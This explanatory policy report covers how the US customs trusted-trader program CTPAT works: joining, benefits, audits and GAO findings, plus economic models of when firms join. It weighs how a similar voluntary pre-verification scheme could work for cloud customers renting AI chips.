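# What draws firms into voluntary trusted programs, and what could draw cloud customers into pre-verification

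## How voluntary trusted programs work, and what a cloud equivalent would be

In a voluntary trusted program, a firm accepts checks in advance and receives lighter treatment in return. Customs agencies run many of these programs. An agency cannot open every container that reaches its ports, so it has to guess which ones to search, and it can judge a firm more easily if the firm has already shown it its security arrangements. The firm's goods get through customs faster. The agency gets better security in places where it has little authority, such as foreign factories, and its inspectors can spend their time on cargo they know less about. Because joining is optional, a firm will join only if it expects the gains to exceed the costs of joining and staying in, which economists call the participation condition.

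Like customs agencies, companies that rent out AI chips over the internet deal with strangers, and some researchers want these companies to find out who their largest customers are. Customs has run a voluntary trusted program for 25 years, so its example shows how the parts of such a program work together.

The main US program for traders is the Customs Trade Partnership Against Terrorism (CTPAT). U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) started it in November 2001, two months after the September 11 attacks, and Congress wrote it into law in the SAFE Port Act of 2006. CTPAT had almost 11,000 members in August 2025, according to *Supply Chain Security* (2026), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO). Importers made up 30 percent of members. Trucking companies on US–Canada routes and foreign manufacturers made up 18 percent each, and the rest were mostly customs brokers, other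 carriers and freight consolidators.

By the program's count, members brought in over 51 percent of US imports by value in fiscal year 2023. WCO News, the magazine of the World Customs Organization, gives 51.2 percent, but for all of CBP's trade partnership programs together. A share by value gives more weight to firms that import expensive goods in bulk, so it doesn't mean that members brought in half of all shipments. CBP oversees the members with a small staff, which had 157 people in July 2025, or about one for every 70 members. The budget has been $40.5 million a year since 2020.

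### An importer joins CTPAT

To join the program, an imaginary company that imports furniture from a factory in Vietnam would need a history of moving cargo internationally, which the U.S. Code requires, and would apply through an online portal. The *Privacy Impact Assessment* from DHS, CBP's parent department, describes an application in two parts. The first covers details of the business and its owners. The second is a security profile, in which the company explains in its own words how it meets each of the program's criteria for its type of business.

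The criteria cover twelve areas. Our furniture importer must have a written process for screening its business partners, including checks for money laundering and terrorist funding. It must control who issues the high-security seals on its containers, keep unauthorized people out of its warehouses, screen job applicants, test its computer networks, and start an internal investigation as soon as it learns of a security incident. Many of these requirements extend to the Vietnamese factory and the trucking firm that collects the goods. This is a large part of the program's benefit to CBP, which, unlike the importer, can't threaten to buy elsewhere. CBP updated the criteria in 2020 for the first time since 2001.

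One of CBP's supply chain security specialists then reads the file. According to a CBP notice in the Federal Register (2025), written for a pilot with logistics firms, the specialist points out deficiencies, works with the applicant to fix them, and either approves the application or turns it down. By law, CBP is to finish within 90 days where practicable, and it must carry out a background investigation as well as review documents. An approved company becomes "certified", or Tier 1.

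Benefits start at that moment, before anyone from CBP has visited a warehouse. The law limits the resulting risk by capping the benefit. CBP's Automated Targeting System uses a set of rules to give every arriving shipment a risk score, and shipments with high scores are more likely to be examined. For a Tier 1 member, CBP may lower the score by at most 20 percent of the threshold that marks a shipment as high-risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the threshold is 200 points. The largest Tier 1 reduction is then 40 points, so a shipment scoring 230 could drop to 190, below the threshold, while one scoring 260 could drop only to 220 and would still be high-risk.

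The next step is validation, in which a CBP specialist visits the member to check that its practices match its security profile, including at foreign locations in its supply chain. Under the statute, CBP is supposed to complete validation within a year of certification where practicable. Under CBP's notice for the logistics pilot, the specialist only has to contact the member and arrange the visit within a year. In either case, a firm can receive lighter treatment for many months based on its paperwork.

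A company that passes becomes Tier 2 and can get lower risk scores, fewer examinations, and priority when CBP wants to search its cargo. Members whose practices exceed the criteria can reach Tier 3, where benefits may include expedited release of cargo at every threat level. The benefits GAO lists also include dedicated lanes at land and sea ports and reciprocal treatment by some foreign customs agencies. WCO News reports that 98 percent of members comply with the criteria, but the figure comes from the program itself and covers only firms it has already screened.

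CBP may withdraw some or all benefits from a member that no longer meets the requirements, and it must suspend or expel one that knowingly gives false information during validation. The member can appeal, and the Secretary of Homeland Security has 180 days to decide.

CBP has been more lenient in practice than its rules are. Its staff search a database of seizures for members' names every day. GAO counted 480 members with some involvement in about 2,200 security incidents, most often drug seizures, in fiscal years 2020 through 2024. CBP's guidance called for an analysis after every such incident, but staff carried out 35. According to its records, CBP suspended or removed 166 of the 480 members, but GAO found 30 apparent duplicates and some gaps in those records, so the true number is uncertain.

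Membership benefits stop working as an incentive once a firm has joined if the agency rarely withdraws them. In September 2021, officers seized prescription medication in a case involving an airline that belonged to the program. Staff noted that they would not analyze the incident and gave no reason. CBP did not suspend the airline until October 2023, after 37 more incidents. It reinstated the airline in April 2024, and the airline was involved in another 76 incidents by the end of that September, including one on the day it returned. These counts probably overstate the airline's fault, because it carries other people's parcels, CBP logs every member connected with a seizure before determining who was at fault, and around that time CBP also began logging minor trademark seizures. Still, no one at CBP had written down why the airline kept its privileges.

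CBP has since changed its procedures, and by May 2026 GAO had closed all six of its recommendations as implemented, including one for written criteria on suspension and removal. CBP now has a table that matches types of incident with penalties. Closure means the procedures exist, but it is too early to tell how strictly CBP applies them.

### A customer rents AI chips

Suppose a twenty-person start-up wants to train a model on 512 AI chips for a month. Buying the chips would cost millions of dollars, so it rents them from a cloud provider, a company that rents out machines in its data centers. The details vary by provider, but renting usually takes four steps.

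The start-up opens an account by giving a contact address and company name and accepting the provider's terms. The provider then runs a billing check. For a small customer, this may just mean confirming that a payment card works, while a customer that wants to pay by monthly invoice can expect a credit check. Providers have good reason to be careful with new accounts, because thieves use stolen cards to rent machines and mine cryptocurrency.

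The start-up next needs a quota, the cap that a provider sets on how much of a resource an account may use. New accounts commonly start with little or no quota for the most powerful chips. The start-up files a request that names the type of chip, the region and the number it wants, often with a sentence or two on the purpose, and the provider grants all, part or none of it. The last step is provisioning, when the provider assigns actual machines to the account and switches them on. A quota does not guarantee that machines are available, so a customer with a quota of 512 chips can still find that the region has none free. Large users often negotiate a contract that reserves capacity for this reason.

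By now the provider knows that the start-up can pay and that its account does not look fraudulent, but it may know very little about who owns the company. Sellers use know-your-customer (KYC) checks to find out who a customer is, who owns it and what it will do with the product. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) recounts how banks developed these checks to counter money laundering and terrorist financing, and proposes applying them to cloud computing. For compute, the checks listed in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) cover the customer's identity, its beneficial owners (the people who ultimately own or control it), its key personnel and its stated purpose.

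Training the most capable AI models takes enormous computing power, which relatively few companies can supply, so AI governance researchers see those suppliers as a practical place to detect who is attempting it. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed that the US government have providers keep records on high-risk customers and report them. The scheme would apply above a compute threshold that would change over time and leave ordinary users unaffected. A government that doesn't know who is using large amounts of compute also cannot enforce a rule that developers must report large training runs.

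### What pre-verification would add, and who could run it

Pre-verification means completing know-your-customer (KYC) and related checks before asking for computing capacity, so that later requests pass more quickly. A start-up might submit its ownership documents and a description of its work in January. If it needed 512 chips in June, the provider could go straight to the quota decision. A careful provider might ask much the same questions in June anyway, but the start-up would have answered them when it was not in a hurry, and would get a faster decision in return.

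This file corresponds to certification in the customs programs. A cloud program would also need a counterpart to validation, a later check that the customer still has the same owners and uses the chips roughly as it declared. Otherwise the status would reflect only the customer's situation on the day it submitted its documents.

Most proposals for compute KYC are compulsory. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would require providers to refuse compute above a set threshold to any unverified customer. Verification would then work as a license that every large customer needs. In a voluntary trusted program, unverified customers can still buy compute, but they wait longer or start with a smaller quota. Customers have more reason to sign up when that disadvantage is larger.

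The obvious candidate to run the checks is the provider, which already holds the account data, the bills and the usage logs. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) shows how far these records go. For each customer, a provider can estimate total computation as

FLOP = peak FLOP per second × utilization × active seconds × number of chips,

where FLOP stands for floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of a computer. If each of the start-up's 512 chips can do 10^15 operations a second and runs at half that rate for 30 days, the total comes to about 6.6 × 10^23. The proposal has providers send such totals twice a year to accredited auditors or to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that administers export controls.

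But a provider sees only what its customers do on its own machines. Someone who wants to stay under a threshold can split the work among several providers, a weakness that both *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* identify. *Near-Term Verification Methods* suggests a platform on which providers share information, though that is a lot to ask of competitors. Providers also earn money from every customer they approve, which gives them a reason to avoid asking awkward questions.

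A private certifier could check a customer once and issue a status that several providers accept. That would spare customers repeated paperwork and might catch some of the splitting, but it would create a conflict of interest if the customer pays the certifier. There is a partial precedent in customs law, where the U.S. Code required the Department of Homeland Security to plan a one-year voluntary pilot of outside firms as CTPAT validators. In GAO's account of the program two decades later, CBP's own specialists do the validating.

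A government agency could check applicants against information that no private firm holds, and it would have no sales at stake. But it would have difficulty offering a reward. CBP can offer fewer inspections because it does the inspecting, whereas cloud providers control quotas and provisioning. A government that verified a customer could not give that customer priority without the providers' agreement. Otherwise, it would have to offer relief from a burden it imposes itself, such as an export license requirement.

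The US government has tried that second approach with data centers. In 2024, BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* created the Data Center VEU, a route for supplying chips to pre-approved foreign data centers. The approval went to the data center, and the customers who rented its chips did not apply for anything. According to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, the US rule on remote access that took effect on November 19, 2026 removed this authorization. The rule has an exception for chip transactions in the United Arab Emirates that involve only certain preapproved entities.

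That rule, set out in BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), does take cloud customers into account, but it is compulsory. An exporter needs a license if it knows that its chips are going to a data center that gives large amounts of computing power to companies with headquarters, or an ultimate parent, in China, Macau or another place under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million in total processing performance (TPP), the measure of chip computing power in US export rules. To show that it had no such knowledge, the exporter has to keep records of the data center's KYC checks, including who owns the data center's customers. If a data center cannot or will not supply enough information, that is a red flag the exporter must resolve before it ships, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). An earlier attempt,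 Executive Order 14110, was also compulsory. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites this 2023 order on AI by President Biden as a precedent for identity checks on foreign cloud customers, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

None of these US measures is a voluntary government program that verifies cloud customers in advance, though a smaller scheme could exist in another country. The November 2026 rule has raised the baseline burden, meaning the questions and delays that a customer faces without special status. A customer that must document its owners for one data center already has most of the paperwork it would need for pre-verification at another, if that one accepts it.

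## When joining pays

Our furniture importer now has to decide whether CTPAT is worth the trouble. If it joins, CBP will open fewer of its containers, but it will spend money every year on seals, staff, warehouse security and paperwork. Joining pays when

N × (p₀ − p₁) × C + G ≥ K

Here N is the number of shipments the firm imports each year. CBP inspects a non-member's shipment with probability p₀ and a member's with probability p₁. C is the firm's cost per inspection, including the delay, G is the yearly value of any other gains, and K is the yearly cost of joining and staying in.

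In an invented example, CBP inspects 6 percent of non-members' shipments and 2 percent of members'. Each inspection costs the importer $1,000, membership costs $30,000 a year, and fewer inspections are the only gain. Membership then saves an average of 0.04 × $1,000 = $40 per shipment, so an importer needs 750 shipments a year to break even. An importer with 200 shipments a year would lose $22,000 by joining, while one with 5,000 would gain $170,000.

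Two of these numbers are close to real ones. *Securing the Containerized Supply Chain* (Bakshi and Gans, 2010) gives the inspection rate for non-members as about 5 to 6 percent, and *The Post-9/11 Global Framework for Cargo Security* (Peterson and Treat, 2008) cites a University of Virginia study that put the yearly cost to importers at just over $30,000. The 2 percent and the $1,000 are only there to make the sums easy.

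Large importers join first because the savings grow with every shipment and most of the costs do not. Writing a process for screening business partners costs about as much for 200 containers as for 5,000. Some costs do grow with volume, such as high-security seals. If seals and extra checks took $10 out of each $40 saving, the break-even point on the $30,000 in fixed costs would rise to 1,000 shipments.

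Size matters less if delays cost a firm little. *Securing Containerized Supply Chain through Public and Private Partnership* (Nikoofal, Pourakbar and Gümüş, 2022) includes this in its condition for when joining pays, by writing the cost of an inspection as hours of waiting times the firm's cost per hour. For an example based on the ten largest US importers by sea, the paper assumes that an hour's delay to a twenty-foot container costs $60 for fruit, $6 for most other goods, and nothing for Home Depot and Lowe's. If an inspection takes 24 hours and membership cuts the inspection rate by four percentage points, Dole, with 220,200 container units a year, would save about $12.7 million. Target, with 590,300, would save about $3.4 million, and Home Depot, with 388,000, would save nothing. The zero is surely too low, since late lumber costs someone money, but a fruit company plausibly cares far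 more about delay than a hardware chain of the same size.

The same model gives a value to one of the other gains in G. Smugglers are less likely to use the containers of a member with better security, so its expected losses fall. In the example, Samsung and LG join even if inspections aren't cut, because the model assumes that a breach would cost them a lot. That result deserves little weight, because the estimate of losses relies on share prices, and the $70,800 price listed for LG is probably in Korean won.

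### Four kinds of reward

An agency or a cloud provider can offer members four main kinds of reward: relief, priority, access and standing. Relief means fewer inspections, smaller deposits or less paperwork than other firms face. Priority gets members through the same steps sooner. Access gives them something that other firms cannot have at all, and standing makes buyers prefer to deal with them. In the formula, relief is mostly the fall from p₀ to p₁, priority reduces the loss from each inspection by shortening the delay, and access and standing add to G.

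**Relief from a burden.** Relief is worth only as much as the burden it removes. Suppose CBP kept inspecting 2 percent of members' shipments but cut the rate for non-members from 6 percent to 2.5 percent. Membership would then save $5 per shipment, and the break-even point would rise from 750 shipments to 6,000. If CBP inspected non-members at 2 percent too, no importer, however large, would gain from relief, even though members' treatment would not have changed. Likewise, if a cloud provider gives an unverified start-up its 512 chips on the afternoon it asks, pre-verification has no wait to shorten.

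**Priority in a queue.** Priority is worth less to each firm as more firms have it. If 100 containers are waiting for inspectors who clear ten an hour, and none has priority, the average wait is about five hours. If ten containers belong to members and go first, they wait half an hour on average, and the rest wait five and a half hours. If 90 belong to members, those wait four and a half hours on average, only half an hour less than without the program. If all 100 do, the average wait is about five hours again, and every firm is also paying the program's costs.

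Firms still have a reason to join despite this dilution. In this example, the average outsider waits five hours longer than the average member, however many members there are. When 90 containers have priority, the other ten wait nine and a half hours on average. As a program grows, the reason to join shifts from getting ahead to avoiding being last.

Priority is also hard to value when queues are rare. One proposed benefit of CTPAT was a place at the front of the line when a port reopens after a disaster, which Bakshi and Gans call "more speculative" than fewer inspections. If an importer believed the promise and thought there was a 1 percent chance each year of a closure in which an early place would save it $500,000, the promise would be worth $5,000 a year.

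**Access.** Access can attract small firms that relief does not, because its value depends on the firm's best alternative, not on how many shipments it has. Suppose a start-up could earn $500,000 from a project on the newest chips, which only verified customers can rent, and $480,000 on older chips that anyone can rent. Access is then worth $20,000 to it, so it would not go through checks that cost $30,000. A license exception is relief if the firm would have got a license anyway after some months and legal fees, and access if the government would have refused.

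**Standing with buyers.** Trusted status improves a firm's standing with buyers only if they care about the status and can check it. Nikoofal and colleagues point out that the European Commission has a public page where anyone can look up whether a firm is an authorized economic operator, the EU's trusted-trader status. An importer that sells sofas to households gains little standing this way, since its customers have never heard of such programs. The Vietnamese factory that supplies it might gain a lot if a large American retailer preferred certified suppliers. If every competing factory is also certified, the factory needs its certificate only to avoid losing contracts. Smugglers can also use a public list. In Nikoofal and colleagues' model, they see which firms have not joined and consider this when choosing whose containers to use.

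### A fixed number of inspections

So far the inspection rate for non-members has stayed put while firms joined. It may not. Suppose that CBP has enough inspectors to open 5 percent of all shipments and always uses them fully. Half of the cargo is in the program, and CBP inspects that half at 2 percent. Members then account for 1 of the 5 percentage points. The other 4 fall on the remaining half of the cargo, which therefore faces an inspection rate of 8 percent. In general,

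non-member rate = (overall rate − member share × member rate) ÷ (1 − member share)

The table keeps the invented costs of $1,000 an inspection and $30,000 a year.

| Share of cargo in the program | Member rate | Non-member rate | Shipments needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2% | 5.75% | 800 |
| 50% | 2% | 8% | 500 |
| 80% | 2% | 17% | 200 |

Each firm that joins makes it more expensive for the others to stay out, which can lead more of them to join. The importer with 200 shipments, which would have lost $22,000 by joining in the first example, breaks even once 80 percent of cargo is in the program. If it still stays out, CBP inspects 17 percent of its shipments, although nothing about the firm has changed. The extra inspections are a good use of inspectors if the remaining outsiders are riskier than the members, but they are hard on outsiders that are merely small. At a member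 share of about 97 percent, CBP would be inspecting every non-member shipment, and beyond that it would have to inspect members more or leave some inspectors idle.

The result depends on CBP keeping its inspectors fully occupied. If CBP inspects less as firms join, non-members face the same inspection rate as before and a shorter queue. In Nikoofal and colleagues' model, members' lower inspection rates cut waiting times for non-members too. Outsiders then have less reason to join, because they already get part of the benefit. An agency that wants more members therefore has a reason to move the spare inspections to non-members, however risky it thinks they are.

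A 2 percent inspection rate may not be enough to keep members honest. Chassang, Del Carpio and Kapon (2020), in *Making the Most of Limited Government Capacity*, argue that the same enforcement capacity can lead to two different outcomes. If most firms comply, the agency can deter the odd cheat by concentrating its few inspections on it, but if most firms cheat, the same inspections are spread too thin to change behavior much. A low inspection rate for members is therefore safer in a program whose members mostly comply already.

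### Bakshi and Gans's model of CTPAT

The calculations above take the inspection rates as given. Bakshi and Gans, in *Management Science*, let CBP choose them in a game with importers and terrorists. CBP moves first, deciding how often to inspect containers at each risk score, how thoroughly to inspect them, and how often to audit members. Importers then decide whether to join. Terrorists move last and try to smuggle a weapon in whichever container gives them the best prospects.

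More thorough inspections miss less but take longer, which delays everyone in the queue. Importers will accept delay only until its expected cost reaches a certain fraction of the cargo's value. CBP's only aim is to minimize the expected damage from an attack. It doesn't have enough inspection capacity to remove the threat within the importers' limit, so it inspects as thoroughly as that limit allows. A firm joins if its extra security costs, audit costs and expected delay costs as a member add up to no more than its expected delay costs as a non-member. This is the participation condition without G.

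In equilibrium, only firms whose compliance costs are low relative to the value of their cargo join. The program lowers CBP's expected loss and leaves importers no worse off than they would be without it. But the model assumes that joining makes a firm's containers safer, and whether CTPAT actually does this is the most important question.

In the model, a member that skips the security work saves its compliance cost, but if an audit catches it, it loses the delay savings of membership and pays a penalty of up to k times those savings. The member most tempted to cheat is the one that barely gains from joining, whose compliance cost equals its savings. To keep that member honest, CBP has to audit at least 1 ÷ (1 + k) of its members each year, or half of them if the penalty equals the savings (k = 1). When Bakshi and Gans wrote, CBP was planning to recheck members only once every three years.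 By the same formula, that would be enough if the penalty were twice the savings. They note that leaving out other benefits of membership may have made their audit rate too high.

According to the abstract of Bakshi and Gans's paper, CBP "may have the opportunity to use strategic delay" as an incentive to join. The agency would inspect some risky containers more often than security requires. Non-members own more of those containers, so the extra delay would fall mainly on them and push some into the program. The mathematics allows for this only under a certain condition, and Bakshi and Gans report that deliberate over-inspection was never the best policy in their numerical tests, so the paper gives no example in which CBP should do it. An agency with a fixed number of inspections would put pressure on non-members anyway, without intending any delay.

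The other result is that more inspection capacity lowers membership, which seems odd at first. One might expect more inspections to make non-members' lives harder. But in the model non-members' expected delay cost is already at the most they will tolerate, which can be called L. Combining that limit with the joining condition gives

the most a firm will pay to join = L × (1 − member rate ÷ non-member rate)

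The amount a firm will pay therefore depends on the ratio of the two rates. With rates of 2 and 6 percent, it will pay up to two-thirds of L. If extra inspectors let CBP raise the rates to 10 and 20 percent, the gap grows from 4 points to 10, but each inspection involves a shorter wait, and the firm will pay only half of L. Bakshi and Gans explain the result from CBP's side, saying that an agency that can inspect more at the port has less need for security further up the supply chain.

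They prove this only for a special case, in which membership lowers risk in a regular way and the best level of thoroughness changes smoothly. Nikoofal and colleagues reach a similar conclusion more simply, arguing that more capacity shortens waits, which makes avoiding an inspection less valuable. In their example, the fruit importers Dole and Chiquita are in the smallest group of members when there is one inspection facility, but join only in the largest group when there are five. Neither model has been tested against CTPAT's actual membership.

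There are several reasons to be careful with Bakshi and Gans's model. It assumes that delay costs every firm the same share of its cargo's value, so delaying a shipment of bananas costs as much as delaying bricks of equal value. It also assumes that CBP ignores importers' delay costs except where they hit the limit, and that terrorists attempt only one attack and gain whatever the United States loses. A drug smuggler, who can send many loads and accept losing some, would behave differently, and most of the security incidents that GAO counted among members were drug seizures. Bakshi and Gans say that the main inputs, such as how compliance costs vary between firms, are hard to estimate.

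### Harrington's argument for going easy on good firms

In 1988 the economist Winston Harrington tried to explain why firms obey environmental rules when inspections are rare and fines are small. *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement* (Cason and Gangadharan, 2006) describes his model. The regulator sorts firms into a lenient group, which it inspects rarely and fines lightly, and a strict group, which it inspects often and fines heavily. A firm caught cheating in the lenient group moves to the strict one, and a firm found complying in the strict group has some chance of moving back.

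Cason and Gangadharan's experiment illustrates this. In the strict group, the chance of inspection is 50 percent and the fine is $300 in the experiment's currency, so cheating costs a firm $150 a period on average. Complying costs $200, so a firm considering only one period should cheat. But suppose a firm found complying at an inspection has a 90 percent chance of returning to the lenient group, where cheating costs only $10 a period on average. If each period's costs count for 10 percent less than those of the period before, their formulas give a total expected cost of $1,500 for always cheating, and about $877 for complying until the firm returns to the lenient group and then cheating there. If the chance of returning is only 10 percent, the second strategy costs about $1,737, and the firm is better off always cheating.

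Economists call this effect leverage. The regulator gets more compliance than its fines alone would produce, because firms that lose lenient treatment want it back. Inspecting good firms less can therefore raise compliance overall, since it gives other firms a reason to return to good standing. In a customs program, the members are the group treated leniently.

In the model, firms with low compliance costs always comply, firms with high costs never do, and those in between comply in the strict group and cheat in the lenient one. A good record is therefore partly a sign that the regulator hasn't inspected the firm recently. By this logic, a CTPAT member with few seizures might be careful or might be seldom inspected, and CBP can't tell which without some random checks.

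Cason and Gangadharan tested the model on 114 students at Purdue University, who chose whether to comply or cheat over dozens of rounds. With the numbers above, the theory predicts that everyone complies in the strict group and nobody does in the lenient one. Actual compliance was 63 percent in the strict group and 11 percent in the lenient group, so the incentive had the predicted effect, but a weaker one. The subjects were also students playing for about $13, and customs managers may respond differently.

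There is also evidence from real regulators. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) models US air pollution enforcement, in which plants with repeated or serious violations face tougher treatment. It estimates that pollution damages would rise by 164 percent if regulators ignored past records and kept fines constant. The estimate comes from a simulation fitted to plants' actual behavior, not from a trial. An earlier study of Canadian petroleum storage sites, cited by Cason and Gangadharan, found that inspections deter later violations, though only slightly.

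Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, objects that Harrington's results depend heavily on the assumptions that all firms are identical and that the regulator knows their compliance costs, and may not hold without them. This is a serious problem for a trusted program, since importers differ a great deal and CBP doesn't know what security costs each of them. *Regulatory dealing* explains the same facts differently. A regulator may overlook violations in one place to get a firm to behave better in another. Leniency toward a firm with a bad record could then be part of a bargain, and an outsider who saw only the record would mistake it for neglect.

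Regulators also make mistakes. Greenberg's 1984 model, as Cason and Gangadharan describe it, has a third group for habitual offenders that firms can never leave. This group can greatly reduce violations, but if inspectors sometimes blame innocent firms, every firm eventually ends up in it. The problem is severe in customs, because smugglers hide drugs in the containers of unknowing importers. A rule that permanently expelled members after any seizure would eventually remove all the honest firms.

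The strength of an expulsion threat depends on how much a firm gains from membership. Harrington's firms cannot opt out of regulation, but a CTPAT member can leave the program. In the first example, the importer with 750 shipments saves $30,000 a year and spends $30,000, so it would lose nothing by giving up both the status and the security work. The threat works better on an importer with 5,000 shipments, which would lose $170,000 a year. The agency must also be willing to carry out the threat, and CBP let one airline keep its benefits through 37 further incidents.

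Cason and Gangadharan report an experiment by Alm and colleagues on audits that look only at future behavior. People cheated until an audit caught them, complied for the two periods in which they knew more audits were coming, and then could cheat again. Audits that also covered earlier periods produced more compliance. Customs inspectors can rarely check past shipments, because a container that passed through the port last year is gone. A cloud provider that keeps its usage logs could check them, so a verified customer could still lose its status over something it did months earlier.

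## Fewer inspections and priority processing for trusted traders

CTPAT's main reward for an importer is a smaller chance that CBP will inspect its cargo. CBP has published figures on how much lower members' inspection rates are. In 2017, GAO tried to check members' benefits against CBP's own records but found the records too unreliable to do so.

### How CBP delivers the reward

CBP lowers the risk scores that its Automated Targeting System gives to member importers' shipments, rather than setting a separate inspection rate for members. GAO reported in 2008 that CBP's strategy included mandatory examinations for all high-risk shipments. The reduction therefore spares a member a mandatory examination only when it brings a shipment's score below the high-risk threshold.

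Suppose an importer has 1,000 shipments a year and the threshold is still the invented 200 points. Sixty of its shipments score above 200, and 25 of those score below 240. The largest deduction the law allows in Tier 1, 40 points, would save this importer 25 examinations. A second importer also has 60 shipments above 200, but they all come from one supplier whose goods score 300, so the deduction would save it none. A third importer has such a clean record that none of its shipments reach 200, so it would gain nothing either. Importers don't see their scores, so none of the three knows which case it is in.

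The deductions grow with each tier, but GAO's summary of the statute gives no figure for Tiers 2 and 3. The law requires CBP to extend benefits to members in those tiers. These benefits "may include" fewer examinations but don't have to, so no importer has a legal claim to a particular inspection rate. Officers can also examine any shipment for any reason, whatever its score.

Only importers and exporters have tiers. In 2008 CBP officials told GAO that they had considered tiers for truckers, brokers and other members but could not find anything more to offer them after validation. They thought these firms benefited mainly by becoming more attractive to customers.

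Other rewards shorten delays. Once CBP has validated a trucking company, the company can use the Free and Secure Trade (FAST) lanes at many crossings on the Canadian and Mexican borders. If CBP selects a member's cargo for examination, it moves that cargo ahead of non-members' cargo "to the extent possible and practicable", according to the benefits list that CBP gave GAO for its 2017 review. Members also get priority when one of CBP's industry centers has to settle a question about whether goods may enter.

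Some members can also receive most of a large shipment sooner when CBP examines only part of it. If the furniture importer brings in ten containers and CBP wants to examine one, a non-member must leave all ten at the port until CBP has finished. A Tier 2 or Tier 3 importer can take the other nine to its own premises, as long as it keeps them sealed and available for inspection. The importer must also belong to Importer Self-Assessment, a CBP program in which importers monitor their own compliance with customs law.

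The AQUA Lane lets a qualifying shipping line start unloading before CBP has cleared the ship, although no container can leave until CBP releases it. The line has to deliver all its containers to a terminal operator that is also a CTPAT member, which gives terminals a reason to join. CBP tried this at four ports, announced 16 more in late 2016, and planned to cover the remaining seaports in early 2017.

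The last reward matters only after a major disruption, when CBP processes members' shipments right after goods the government has designated national priorities. Suppose a port reopens with 12,000 containers waiting and clears 1,000 a day. If 2,000 hold priority goods and 5,000 belong to members, the members' containers leave between the third and seventh days and everyone else's between the eighth and twelfth. GAO cites a 2002 simulation, sponsored by the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton, in which weapons hidden in containers shut every US seaport for 12 days, at an estimated cost of $58 billion in lost revenue.

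### What GAO found in 2005 and 2008

When the program began, CBP gave firms benefits as soon as it received their signed agreements to take part, without reading their security profiles. In February 2004 it began reviewing each firm's profile and customs record first. For GAO's *Cargo Security* (2005), auditors interviewed CBP officials and reviewed a selection of member files and the database CBP used to track members. Many files were incomplete, and the database had serious errors. By November 2004, CBP had certified 4,153 members and validated 409 of them, so about 90 percent of certified members were eligible for lighter treatment without a validation.

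The validations were also limited. CBP agreed the scope of each one with the company beforehand and checked only a few of the measures in the company's profile. CBP responded that GAO's review put too much emphasis on validation. In its view, the program identified companies that took security seriously, which freed inspectors to concentrate on riskier cargo. That defense is reasonable only if CBP can tell which companies take security seriously, and at the time it relied mostly on what they had written about themselves.

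For the 2008 review, GAO examined 25 validations that CBP completed between March and September 2006 and interviewed 11 validation specialists. By then, CBP had raised the number of specialists from 41 to 156, validated 79 percent of certified members, and begun withholding the larger inspection benefits from importers until it had validated them.

But the new checks also had weaknesses. Specialists recorded their findings in a computer questionnaire that filled in "no" by default, so a "no" could mean that a firm had failed a check or that the specialist had skipped the question. CBP also gave GAO three validation reports as typical examples. In two of the three cases, the letter telling the member it was eligible for Tier 2 or Tier 3 also listed security problems it still had to fix. Neither the 25 validations nor the three reports were a random sample, so they can't show how common such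 problems were.

Both reviews asked whether members had earned lighter treatment, and neither set out to measure whether they received it.

### The 2017 review

CBP stated in its 2014 benefits guide that Tier 3 members' entries were 9 times less likely than non-members' to undergo a security examination, and that Tier 2 members' were about 3.5 times less likely. In its fiscal 2016 budget justification, CBP told Congress that member importers were 4 to 6 times less likely to face a security or compliance examination.

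If the inspection rate for non-members is 6 percent, CBP's claims imply rates of about 1.7 percent for Tier 2 and 0.7 percent for Tier 3. At the invented cost of $1,000 per inspection, Tier 2 would save an importer about $43 a shipment and Tier 3 about $53. Even if CBP's figures were right, most of the saving would come with Tier 2, so an importer would have little reason to exceed the security criteria just to avoid inspections.

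To see what members actually received, GAO analyzed CBP's data for fiscal years 2011 through 2015. It compared members with non-members on three measures:

- the examination rate, which counts X-ray and gamma-ray scans as well as physical inspections
- the hold rate, or how often CBP stops cargo from leaving the terminal, for example while officers resolve a question about the shipment
- the average processing time, from arrival or the start of a hold until release

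CTPAT members did not consistently get fewer inspections or faster processing than non-members across air, truck, sea and rail, and Tier 2 members did not consistently do better than Tier 1 members. These results surprised the CTPAT director and her staff, who rechecked the data and found what appeared to be errors in the figures or formulas, including in the number of examinations on the southwest border in 2015. The data came from the Dashboard, an internal reporting tool that CBP built in 2012. The program office had not regularly reviewed the Dashboard's data, and CBP staff had not finished testing the tool because they had other priorities.

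GAO judged the data too unreliable to report actual benefits and did not publish the rates. Its analysis still gives reason to doubt CBP's claims, though it doesn't show that members got nothing. Small errors should not hide a fourfold to sixfold difference, so either the errors were large or, in some years and modes of transport, the real difference was much smaller than CBP said. GAO concluded that CBP had probably relied on questionable data since 2012 and could not be sure that members had consistently received the advertised benefits.

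DHS agreed with the finding and said that CBP would replace the Dashboard by the end of June 2017. According to GAO, the work took much longer. CBP produced preliminary examination rates by tier and mode of transport in July 2017, but in early 2018 it was still having trouble importing data from an older system. During 2018 it analyzed the causes of the errors and listed the members whose account status was wrong. A government shutdown then delayed the corrections. CBP documented in March 2019 that it had made them, and GAO closed the recommendation.

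Besides affecting the statistics, the wrong account statuses may have caused some members to miss their deduction and some former members to keep theirs, if the targeting system uses the same records. GAO did not report whether this happened, and its account of the repair included no new inspection rates.

According to CBP, as GAO relayed in January 2026, benefits "can include" reduced examination rates, and a lower risk score generally makes an examination less likely. CBP bases this on how its targeting system works, which is a good reason to expect some reduction. But that doesn't establish the size of the reduction, which an importer needs to know when deciding whether to spend $30,000 a year.

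### Why the benefit is hard to see

A member can't see how many inspections it would have had outside the program. A small importer can also learn very little from one year's count, because chance affects it so much. An importer with 100 shipments a year would expect two inspections as a member at a 2 percent rate, and six as a non-member at a 6 percent rate. If CBP picked shipments by chance at those rates, a member would still have four or more inspections in about one year in seven, and a non-member would have three or fewer about as often.

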